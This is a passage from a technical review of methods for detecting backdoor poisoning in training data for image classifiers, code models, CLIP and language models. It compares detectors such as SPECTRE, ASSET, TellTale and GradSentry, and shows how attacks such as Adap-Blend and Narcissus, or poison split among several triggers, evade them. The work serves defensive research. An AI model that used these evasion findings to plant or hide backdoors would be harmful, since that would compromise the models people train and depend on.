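Text without a trigger got the wrong label about 20% of the time. Distant triggers also added poisoned examples but hardly helped, so the improvement came from the triggers' similarity. Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that similar triggers create one shared region in the model.

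Both conclusions go beyond the evidence, because the study measured success rates and input embeddings but no internal representations. Triggers that share a region could coexist just as well as triggers in separate regions, since they all lead to the same label. A model trained on several similar names may also have learned a looser rule for recognising the trigger, which would explain the results in the table even if the later layers treated each name differently.

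### The layer matters

The argument from a common output applies to the representation that enters the final layer. In earlier layers, signals from different triggers can stay separate because later layers can still merge them.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added two backdoors to a Qwen2.5-7B model that already had one. In t-SNE plots, the triggers followed complicated patterns at layer 17, but in the last layer the new triggers clustered with the original one, away from ordinary inputs. Lin and colleagues explain that the new backdoors overwrite the old one's answer, so all the triggers come to produce similar responses. However, their full method also includes a training term that pulls the triggers' final representations together, which may cause some of the clustering.

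In Gaperon-8B, information about the trigger forms early but does not resemble the eventual output for most of the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the language of a text from its representation. After a trigger that makes the model answer in French, the probes still classified the representation as English throughout the middle and late layers, so a defence that looked for signs of French there would miss the backdoor. Detectors that use only the last layers are more likely to find different triggers together, but those are also the layers where poisoned examples have most in common with clean examples of the target class.

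### Finding the region without labels

The researchers in all these studies knew which inputs carried a trigger, so they could average those inputs' representations to get a direction. A detector has to find the direction in unlabelled data, and it may fail even if all triggers move representations the same way. A single fixed trigger already meets that condition, yet the spectral detector missed nearly all the poison in Hayase and colleagues' attacks with one wave pattern.

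A shared region may also lie close to clean data. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger moved the representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. Words other than the original trigger could also activate the backdoor. If several triggers move harmful prompts into the region that harmless prompts occupy, the triggers' effects have converged, but the prompts don't form a separate group.

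A feature that controls a backdoor isn't necessarily good at detecting it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes the converse point that a feature can flag triggered inputs without helping to cause the behaviour. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, some features could be used to switch off most of a backdoor's effect, but classifiers trained on the features of one backdoor had an average AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the model. Those figures are for the better of two classifiers. The difference between the mean representations of triggered and clean prompts did worse, at 0.47 to 0.67. These tests used equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts and began with a backdoor whose trigger was known. A filter for training data has no known backdoor to learn from, and the poison it looks for is usually much rarer.

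## Whether poisoned examples must stand apart

The detectors in the earlier sections all work only if the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Ordinary training often produces this difference but doesn't guarantee it. There is also a more general argument that no detector can work without an assumption about the data or the attack.

### Triggers and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make this argument in five steps:

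1. Robust statistics can find outliers only by assuming something about the clean data. The theorem behind SPECTRE, for instance, assumes that they follow a Gaussian distribution.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
3. A trigger can be an ordinary object.
4. An ordinary object can act as a trigger even in data that nobody has altered.
5. The data alone therefore can't show whether a pattern is a backdoor or a natural feature, so every detector has to assume something that separates the two.

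Khaddaj and colleagues showed that an ordinary object can serve as a trigger by pasting hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. A classifier trained on the altered collection was more likely to predict "cat" when other images contained a hat. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a classifier trained on the unaltered collection predict "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made a prediction of "deer" more likely.

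These examples show that some triggers look like natural features, not that all of them do. A pixel of one fixed colour in one fixed place is not a natural feature of trucks. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, draw the opposite conclusion from such cases. The lowest error that any detector can reach in telling two distributions P₁ and P₂ apart is

½(1 − TV(P₁, P₂)),

where TV is the total variation distance, which equals 1 when the distributions have no examples in common. If poisoned images never occur naturally, the lowest error is zero, so a perfect detector exists.

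The two arguments are compatible. The hats violate the condition that poisoned images never occur naturally. Even when the condition holds, the formula doesn't tell a defender how to find the perfect detector without knowing the clean distribution. In practice, the defender has to supply that knowledge through clean examples or an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions behind existing defences and a weakness of each:

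| Assumption | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate in representation space | An attacker who knows the defence can reduce the separation |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is neither small nor unusual |
| Poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones | Clean-label poison can help |
| Natural features that many examples share are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

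### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which they tie to the success of the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let g(k) be the network's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other training examples have it. The output measures how strongly the network favours the example's label. The strength of the feature is then

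s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of one more such example. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that equally many training examples have.

A network trained without poison rarely gives triggered inputs the attacker's label, while a network trained with all p poisoned examples usually does. The output must therefore rise steeply somewhere as k, the number of poisoned examples in training, goes from 0 to p. If some natural feature were stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's first.

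Their detector looks for a group of examples that reinforce one another:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each example, fit a weight to every training example, so that adding up the weights of the examples a network trained on predicts its output. Khaddaj and colleagues take this tool, called a datamodel, from earlier work.
3. Search for a group whose members have large weights for one another, compared with the weights of examples outside the group.
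4. Repeat the search from 1,000 random starting points for each of several group sizes, and score each example by how often it ends up in the group.
5. Discard the 10% of examples with the highest scores.

If the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the weights predict the outputs well, the poisoned examples are the unique best group of their size. But finding that group exactly is intractable in general, so the detector swaps examples in and out until no swap improves the group.

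Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Their new detector's scores had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.96. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in every attack, and clean accuracy had fallen by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. SPECTRE did badly, and in one attack it raised accuracy on triggered images only from 19.9% to 20.2%. An earlier method, based on the assumption that poison doesn't help a model classify clean data, did slightly better than the new detector in six attacks. It did clearly worse in one of the other two, where it left accuracy on triggered images at 71%.

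The assumption failed at first in one attack. The dataset had 2,500 poisoned images, so a network trained on half the data saw about 1,250, already plenty to learn the backdoor. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Even with the true poisoned group supplied, the weights separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. Training each network on 30% of the data raised this to 0.99. The output has to rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples, but a defender may not test that number. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by looking at known poisoned images, which a real defender couldn't do.

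They state the assumption for a single trigger, but their definitions suggest what would happen with several. Suppose K triggers are each used in an equal share of the poisoned examples, and each poisoned example gives weight a to examples with its own trigger and none to the rest. The group of all poisoned examples then has strength a/K, while the group for any one trigger has strength a. A search for smaller groups could therefore still find the group for each trigger, but it would have to distinguish these from small groups of naturally similar images.

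### Poison that blends in

Qi and colleagues tested latent separability directly with two attacks designed to make poisoned images blend in, called Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. They trained a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images and compared the results with those for the six ordinary attacks described earlier:

| Measure | Six ordinary attacks | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
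| Silhouette score of the true groups | 0.26 to 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Detection rate, spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Detection rate, activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection rate, SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection rate, SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |
| Attack success rate without a defence | 89% to 99.9% | 76.5% | 97.5% |

Randomly removing as many examples as spectral signatures and SPECTRE did would have caught about 4% of the poison. SPECTRE had found nearly all the poison in every ordinary attack, so its failure shows that a backdoor can work without separating poisoned examples from clean ones in a way that current detectors can find.

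One component of Adap-Blend weakens the trigger and varies it from image to image. With this component alone, SPECTRE still removed 67.3% of the poison, and the attack success rate after retraining was 9.1%. With the other component added, SPECTRE removed 6.9%, and the attack success rate was 69.0%. So varying the trigger was not enough alone to hide the poison. It may have helped, since SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the poison when every image had the same full-strength trigger. But the component also weakened the trigger, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

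When Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to around 1,000, the detectors found considerably more of them. Even with only 150 poisoned images, they still differed somewhat from the clean ones along the direction that best separated the two groups. The researchers computed that direction from the true labels, and the detectors couldn't find the difference without those labels.

Separation also depends on the network. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), including several of the same researchers, tested the two attacks on a ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as the ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE now removed 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison. On traffic signs, it removed no poison from either attack. A defender can choose the network used to inspect the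 data, so a larger one may be worth trying, but the traffic-sign results show that size alone doesn't ensure separation.

Narcissus is a clean-label attack that optimises its trigger to resemble the natural features of the target class. Pan and colleagues tested it with 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 99.7% of the time. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering found none of the 25, and Beatrix found three. The attack is close to the case Khaddaj and colleagues describe, in which the trigger works like a natural feature.

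An earlier paper, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), used clean-label poisoned images that did not visibly contain the trigger. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer to distinguish two classes. Because the representations were fixed, training on the poisoned images could not amplify the trigger or create any separation between poisoned and clean examples.

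Saha and colleagues ran the spectral detector on the class they knew was poisoned and had it discard 135 of the 900 images in that class. Random removal would have caught about 15 of the 100 poisoned images. The detector caught no poisoned images in eight of ten pairs of classes, and 8 and 55 in the other two.

Other detectors can do better in this setting. Pan and colleagues tried the hidden-trigger attack on CIFAR-10, again retraining only the last layer. Spectral signatures removed 53.6% of the poison, SPECTRE 74.4% and Beatrix 89.6%. The earlier failure was therefore partly due to the spectral method and the particular images.

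### Creating a difference

A defender can train a network specifically to treat poisoned and clean examples differently, rather than relying on ordinary training to separate them. ASSET does this with a set of clean images, which don't need labels. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 such images.

The method trains a detector network with two opposing goals. On the clean set, it makes the network's outputs for all classes as equal as possible, by minimising their variance,

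L = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²,

where fᵢ is the output for class i, f̄ is the average output and k is the number of classes. On the suspect data, it pushes a loss up instead. This can be the same variance or, if the data have labels, the usual classification loss. The clean images in the suspect data resemble the clean set, so the two goals roughly cancel out for them. Only the second goal affects the poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

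This cancelling works poorly when poison is rare, because a typical batch then consists almost entirely of clean images. ASSET therefore adds an inner step, in which a small network learns to distinguish suspect images from clean ones using the representations of an ordinarily trained, backdoored network. The main detector then raises the loss only on the images that look most suspicious. ASSET needs the backdoored network's representations only to pick out a group with more poison than average.

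To set the threshold, ASSET puts aside the half of the data with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and flags every example whose loss is too high to fit that curve. It works without a count of the poisoned examples, but it assumes they make up less than half of the data.

In seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET detected between 90.7% and 100% of the poisoned images, including 92% of those from Narcissus, with an average false positive rate of 1.5%. With two standard triggers and from 25 to 25,000 poisoned images, it missed at most 17. The detection rate fell to between 36% and 98% against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and its clean data. Pan and colleagues report similar results for datasets that contained several attacks at once, and ASSET is the only one of these three methods tested this way.

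Confusion training, which Qi and colleagues introduced in their second paper, removes what a backdoored network learned from clean data. It continues training the network on the suspect data together with a set of clean images. The clean images carry more weight than the suspect data and get random wrong labels that change at every step. The network can no longer use ordinary features to predict labels, but the link between the trigger and the target class survives because none of the clean images contains the trigger. An example is suspicious if the network still predicts its given label at the end.

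The method runs for several rounds. After each round, it drops the examples that the network fits worst, so the poisoned share of the remaining data grows. Qi and colleagues used 2,000 clean images by default. These images don't need correct labels, because the backdoored network can label them. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on traffic signs, the detection rate was at least 94.2% and the false positive rate at most 3.5%. These bounds also hold for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. With only 250 clean images, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 reached 21.4%.

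Pan and colleagues measured a 0% detection rate for confusion training against Narcissus. They explain that the Narcissus trigger overlaps with the natural features of the target class, so scrambling the labels of clean images also disrupts the trigger.

In the main experiments on confusion training, each training set contained only one attack. Several triggers shouldn't affect the basic test, which checks only whether the network still fits an example's label. However, the method first identifies the target classes with a two-group model similar to SCAn's, and that model may miss a class that contains many small poisoned groups.

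### Following the loss over time

TellTale, which Gao and colleagues presented in 2025, needs no clean data. It trains a network in the usual way and records the loss of every example after each pass through the data. It then processes these records in four steps:

1. Discard the part of each record from before the network converged, since poisoned and clean examples differ more clearly afterwards.
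2. Compress the rest with an autoencoder, a network that learns a shorter description of its input.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which expresses the sequence as a sum of waves, and keep the size and phase of each wave.
4. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, the algorithm that Guo and colleagues' detector also uses.

On CIFAR-10 with a simple patch trigger, the detection rate was 99.9% and the false positive rate was 0.17%. Using the full records lowered the detection rate to 90.2% and raised the false positive rate to 2.1%. In a similar test without the Fourier transform, the detection rate was 83.3% and the false positive rate was 40.1%. The transform adds no information, because it is reversible, so its benefit must come from changing the distances between examples. DBSCAN groups examples within a fixed radius, and a different radius might have worked better without the transform.

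Gao and colleagues report a detection rate of at least 95.5% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% in all their evaluations. That is slightly too generous, because some of their own results fall outside these limits. On spoken digits, for instance, TellTale detected 94.65% of the poison. They also compared the three methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the false positive rate:

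| Training data | ASSET | Confusion training | TellTale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 90.7%, 1.5% | 12.0%, 8.3% | 95.5%, 0.6% |
| Source-specific trigger | 73.4%, 37.5% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 97.6%, 0.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 65.3%, 24.6% | 93.5%, 4.9% | 95.3%, 2.0% |
| No poison | none, 37.0% | none, 6.6% | none, 1.2% |

ASSET has a serious weakness on clean data, where it would discard about 18,500 of 50,000 good images. The inner step may be responsible, since it looks for the most suspicious images in every batch, even when none of them is poisoned. TellTale did best in every row, but when poison is scarce, even a low false positive rate can remove more clean images than poisoned ones. In the Adap-Blend test, it removed 143 of the 150 poisoned images and about 980 clean ones.

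Some of the poisoned images that TellTale missed may have been harmless. It missed 81 across two of the less reliable triggers, and the backdoored network did not assign 49 of them to the target class. The poison had not taken effect in those 49, so their losses probably looked like those of clean examples.

Gao and colleagues did not test several independent triggers together. DBSCAN can return several clusters, so triggers that the network learns at different speeds wouldn't have to form one group. The nearest evidence comes from BaDLoss, which also tracks losses. It stayed effective when Alex and colleagues combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10, though it discards far more of the data.

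## Detection in code, text and pretrained encoders

Most experiments on the number of triggers used small image classifiers with a few known classes. A model that writes code or text has no target class, so a detector can't examine its training data one class at a time. Some filters compute representations with an encoder that was never trained on the suspect data, so training has not amplified the trigger in those representations. In data collected from the web, poison may also be as rare as one example in ten thousand.

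Spectral detectors have a weaker signal when the data can't be split by class. In the running example, pooling the classes cuts the poisoned share from 9.1% to 1%, and the variance added by the same shift falls to about an eighth of its previous value. The clean data also vary more, because they now include the differences between classes such as deer and ships.

### More directions when poison is scarce

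*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested spectral signatures on models that summarise Python functions in English. The representations came from CodeBERT and CodeT5, two language models for code, after training on the poisoned data. Each attack used only one of three kinds of trigger: a fixed piece of dead code, dead code generated at random from a grammar, or a set of changes adapted to each function. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

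The detector scored each function along the top k directions of variance, with k between 1 and 50, and discarded 10% or 15% of the data. The table gives the average attack success rate after retraining, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Directions used | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 97.8% ± 3.2 | 75.9% ± 11.7 | 90.1% ± 7.9 |
| 10 to 50 | 10.8% ± 6.8 | 82.2% ± 10.4 | 91.7% ± 6.4 |

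The paper concludes that detection needs many eigenvectors at low poisoning rates and few at high rates. The result at 1% strongly supports the claim about low rates. The claim about high rates is doubtful, because at 5% and 10% the intervals overlap heavily and neither choice worked well on average.

The removal budget may explain the poor results at high poisoning rates better than the number of directions does. If 10% of the data is poisoned and the detector discards 10%, every clean example it discards leaves a poisoned one behind. Even a few remaining poisoned examples can keep the attack working. With 5% poison and the best settings, only 0.17% of the remaining examples carried the fixed trigger, so the detector had found about 97% of them, but the attack still succeeded 28% of the time.

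SPECTRE also needed more dimensions when poison was scarce. This effect differs from the one in Dong and colleagues' synthetic data, where the outliers themselves lay in more directions. Suppose a single trigger with a shift of length s appears in 1% of the data. It adds about 0.01s² of variance in one direction, and the detector needs a large k only because many ordinary directions rank above that one. If ten unrelated triggers share 10% of the data, each also adds about 0.01s², but the poison occupies ten directions. Even if the poison directions were known, a detector would need up to ten of them in the second case, compared with one in the first. The code experiments varied the poisoning rate but never mixed triggers, so they are evidence only about the first case.

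A follow-up on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, adds little. With 1% poison, the random dead-code trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 50% when k was raised from 10 to 50. But the share of clean examples in the remaining data was 99.9568% both times, so the detector had found almost the same amount of poison, and something other than detection probably caused the drop. All the success rates in this test are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they were measured on very few examples.

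All the poisoned functions in these experiments had the same false summary. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one training example in twenty had that summary, so a defender could have found the poison by counting repeated summaries, without using representations.

### Poison with no trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies poisoning without a trigger. The models write Python code from English descriptions. In some training examples, the attacker replaces safe code with insecure code that does the same job and leaves the description unchanged. This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor in the usual sense, but it shows how the detectors behave when poisoned examples share no added pattern.

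The experiment used about 1,200 training examples and three models, and took representations from the encoder of each poisoned model. The table gives the spectral detector's detection rate, and its F1 score on CodeT5+, where it did best:

| Poisoned share | CodeBERT | AST-T5 | CodeT5+ | F1 score, CodeT5+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 8% | 28% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 21% | 0.21 |
| 15% | 5% | 6% | 25% | 0.31 |
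| 20% | 2% | 12% | 25% | 0.34 |

The reported precision and detection rates imply that the detector flagged roughly 10% of the data each time, so flagging at random would have caught about 10% of the poison. On two of the models, the detector did little or no better than chance. On CodeT5+, it caught two to three times as much poison as random flagging would have at every poisoning rate.

The F1 score rose with more poison, but the detection rate on CodeT5+ did not. The F1 score rose because a larger share of any flagged set is poisoned when the data contains more poison. Improta instead interprets the rise as a sign that detection improves. The highest F1 score was 0.34. At 20% poison, a perfect ranking that flagged the same number of examples would score only 0.67, and random flagging would score 0.13.

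One would expect poor results here because the encoder takes the description as input, and the attacker changed only the code. The encoder's representation of a poisoned example therefore has no direct trace of the change. The modest success on CodeT5+ may reflect which kinds of task the attacker chose.

Activation clustering did no better. Its best F1 scores at 20% poison were 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, while flagging every example would score 0.33. On clean data, one version flagged 61% of the examples. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, had the advantage of scanning the part that the attacker had altered. It caught 149 of 240 poisoned examples and flagged 38 of 960 clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.70.

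Improta measured how closely the generated code matched reference solutions but didn't report how often it was insecure, so we can't tell whether the undetected poison had taken effect.

### Scoring each example by its gradient

A detector can also avoid comparing examples with one another. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning example by how it would change the model's output layer. They do this before fine-tuning starts, so the model has not yet learned the backdoor. The method has five steps:

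1. Compute the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the output layer's weights. The result is a matrix G.
2. Keep the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save time.
3. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, which gives p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Compute the spectral entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
5. Set a threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there are no clear peaks, and discard every example above it.

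H is 0 when one singular value dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Two equal values and 14 zeros give 0.25.

Zhao and colleagues tested four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, using Llama-2-7B with 10% of the examples poisoned. The method detected every poisoned example in all 16 tests, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. The false positive rate was close to zero on two datasets and slightly higher on a third. On the fourth, WebQA, the method discarded 8% to 10% of the clean examples, judging by its F1 scores of 70% to 73%. It discarded 10.6% of WebQA when none of the examples were poisoned.

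Their explanation is that a poisoned example has to preserve the model's normal behaviour and also link the trigger to the attacker's output, which spreads its gradient over more directions. The length of the answer offers a simpler explanation. The gradient of the output layer is

G = Σ (pₜ − yₜ)hₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model learns to predict. At position t, pₜ is the model's prediction, yₜ marks the correct token and hₜ is the representation that enters the output layer. A sum of three such terms has at most three non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer can't score above log 3 / log 16, or about 0.40, while a longer one can get close to 1. Every attack in the study used the same added phrase, which invited the reader to click a link, so poisoned answers were longer than they would otherwise have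 been. None of the tests used a target output as short as an ordinary answer, so the score may partly measure length.

The differences between layers support a link with the output, whichever explanation is right. With the automatic threshold, the F1 score was 99.8% at the output layer and almost as high at the best layers near the end of the network. At the best module in the middle of the network it was 18.2%, the same score as flagging every example would give when 10% of the data is poisoned.

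Zhao and colleagues did not vary the number of triggers, although one of the attacks drew on four rare tokens and another placed different triggers in two parts of the prompt. Splitting the poison among several triggers should matter less for this score than for clustering, because an example's score does not depend on how many others share its trigger. Consistent with this, the detection rate stayed at 100% from 1% poison to 90%, whereas the F1 scores of two clustering methods fell to 50% or less once poison made up more than half of the data. Triggers with different outputs could be harder to detect, since some of those outputs might produce gradients similar to those of clean answers.

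### Searching web data with a poisoned model

Image–text datasets are much larger than these. Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on 2.3 million pairs from the web and computed representations with the poisoned model itself, so training had amplified the triggers in those representations.

Comparing each image with a random batch saves time and helps with detection. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the dataset contains about 2,300 poisoned images. In a search of the whole dataset, the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could all be poisoned too, so the image would look as ordinary as a clean one. In a random batch, its neighbours are almost all clean and far away. Sampling therefore splits up large groups of poisoned images, whether they come from one trigger or several.

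Even an excellent ranking produces many false alarms at this scale. For a patch trigger in 0.01% of the pairs, the AUROC was 99.86%. This means that, on average, 0.14% of the clean images, or about 3,200, score higher than a poisoned image, while only about 230 images are poisoned. The defender therefore has to discard many times more data than the attacker poisoned. Removing 1% of the dataset was enough to disable the patch. Removing 10% reduced the success rate of most of the attacks to below 1%, with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

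The search also found a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The original dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a pattern from their model that made it give 92% of test images that caption. A pattern recovered from a publicly released CLIP model, trained on a larger web dataset, worked on 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that natural data can contain patterns that work like triggers, and this is a real example, although here it was correct to flag the pattern.

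### Encoders that never saw the poison

*TraceGuard* (September 2026) filters image–text data before any training on it, using a pretrained CLIP model whose weights stay fixed. This encoder has no reason to respond strongly to the trigger. The filter looks instead for the mismatches and repetitions that an attack leaves in the data. For each pair, it finds the k = 10 pairs with the most similar images and compares their captions with the pair's own:

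S(i) = (1/k) Σ cᵢ·cⱼ,

where cᵢ is the representation of caption i, scaled to length one, and the sum runs over the ten neighbours j. If a street scene has a caption about bananas, its neighbours will have captions about streets, and S(i) will be low. Other features reverse the comparison, count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, and measure whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit its neighbours better. The filter ranks all pairs by these features and looks for pairs that come near the top of several rankings.

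Across 19 attacks, the average detection rate was 98.4% and the average false positive rate was 5.4%. *TraceGuard* also ran Huang and colleagues' detector on the same data, which detected only 7.4% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. It detected 4.8% of them in a patch attack, although the original paper reported a nearly perfect AUROC against a patch. If the comparison used an encoder that had not trained on the poison, the missing amplification would explain the low detection rate.

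Detection with an independent encoder is uncertain because an attack may be detectable with one encoder but not another. For an attack called BadCLIP++, the detection rate was 100% with one pretrained CLIP encoder and 1% with another. For a second attack, the rates with the same two encoders were 0% and 99.6%, respectively.

The filter's results also depend on the amount and mixture of data. Judging from the removal figures, it found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test, where the poison made up about 0.3% of the data. In a separate experiment that varied the poisoning rate, it found none at the four rates tested below 5%, although it discarded 10% of the data each time. On data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture.

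As with the code models, a high detection rate did not always stop the attack. The filter found 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate after training was 94%, slightly higher than without a defence. In a control experiment, removing only the detected poison left the success rate at 79%, and removing all the poison lowered it to 1.6%.

### Several attacks in one image–text dataset

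The three triggers that Huang and colleagues combined were a patch, a colour filter and a slight warping of the image. Detection was worse when the triggers had different targets than when they shared one:

| Image encoder | Each trigger alone | Three triggers, one target | Three triggers, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.6% to 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 96.4% to 97.7% | 96.6% | 86.2% |

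The figures are AUROCs for the density score. When the patch was tested alone on the ResNet, it was in only 0.01% of the data. On both encoders, the score was about four times as likely to rank a poisoned image below a clean one with several targets as with one. Huang and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it suggests that the number of targets can matter more than the number of triggers, as it did for the detectors of backdoored models that Li and colleagues tested.

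For the mixtures of two and four attacks in *TraceGuard*, which all contained 600 poisoned pairs, the table gives the detection rate for each attack. The overall rate for the first row follows from the equal split:

| Mixture | Patch | BadCLIP++ | BadCLIP | ToxicTextCLIP | All poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attacks, equal shares | 4.7% | 100% | absent | absent | 52% |
| Four attacks, equal shares | at least 90% | 0.7% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 70% |
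| Four attacks, unequal shares | at least 90% | 0% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 86% |

The filter found all the patch and BadCLIP++ poison when each attack was the only one in the data. In every mixture it missed almost all of one attack, and which one depended on the other attacks present. This happens because the filter builds several candidate sets of suspects but removes only one, so an attack in a different set survives. The removal budget was not the obstacle, since the filter discarded 5,000 pairs each time. When the number of attacks doubled, the overall detection rate rose from 52% to 70% even though the filter still left one attack almost intact, so an average over attacks can be misleading.

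Another test divided the poison by output, with the attacker using two, four or eight wordings of the target text instead of one while keeping the amount of poison the same. The detection rate stayed at 100% for BadCLIP++ and for an attack that links one concept to another. For Text-Guided Backdoor, which places its trigger in the text, it fell from 100% with one wording to 13% with two, then rose to 24% with four and 29% with eight. With two wordings, this attack worked at least as well as before when there was no defence, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16%. Most of the loss in detection came from the first division, as it did for the spectral detector when Hayase and colleagues added a second pixel, but here further division made the poison slightly easier to find.
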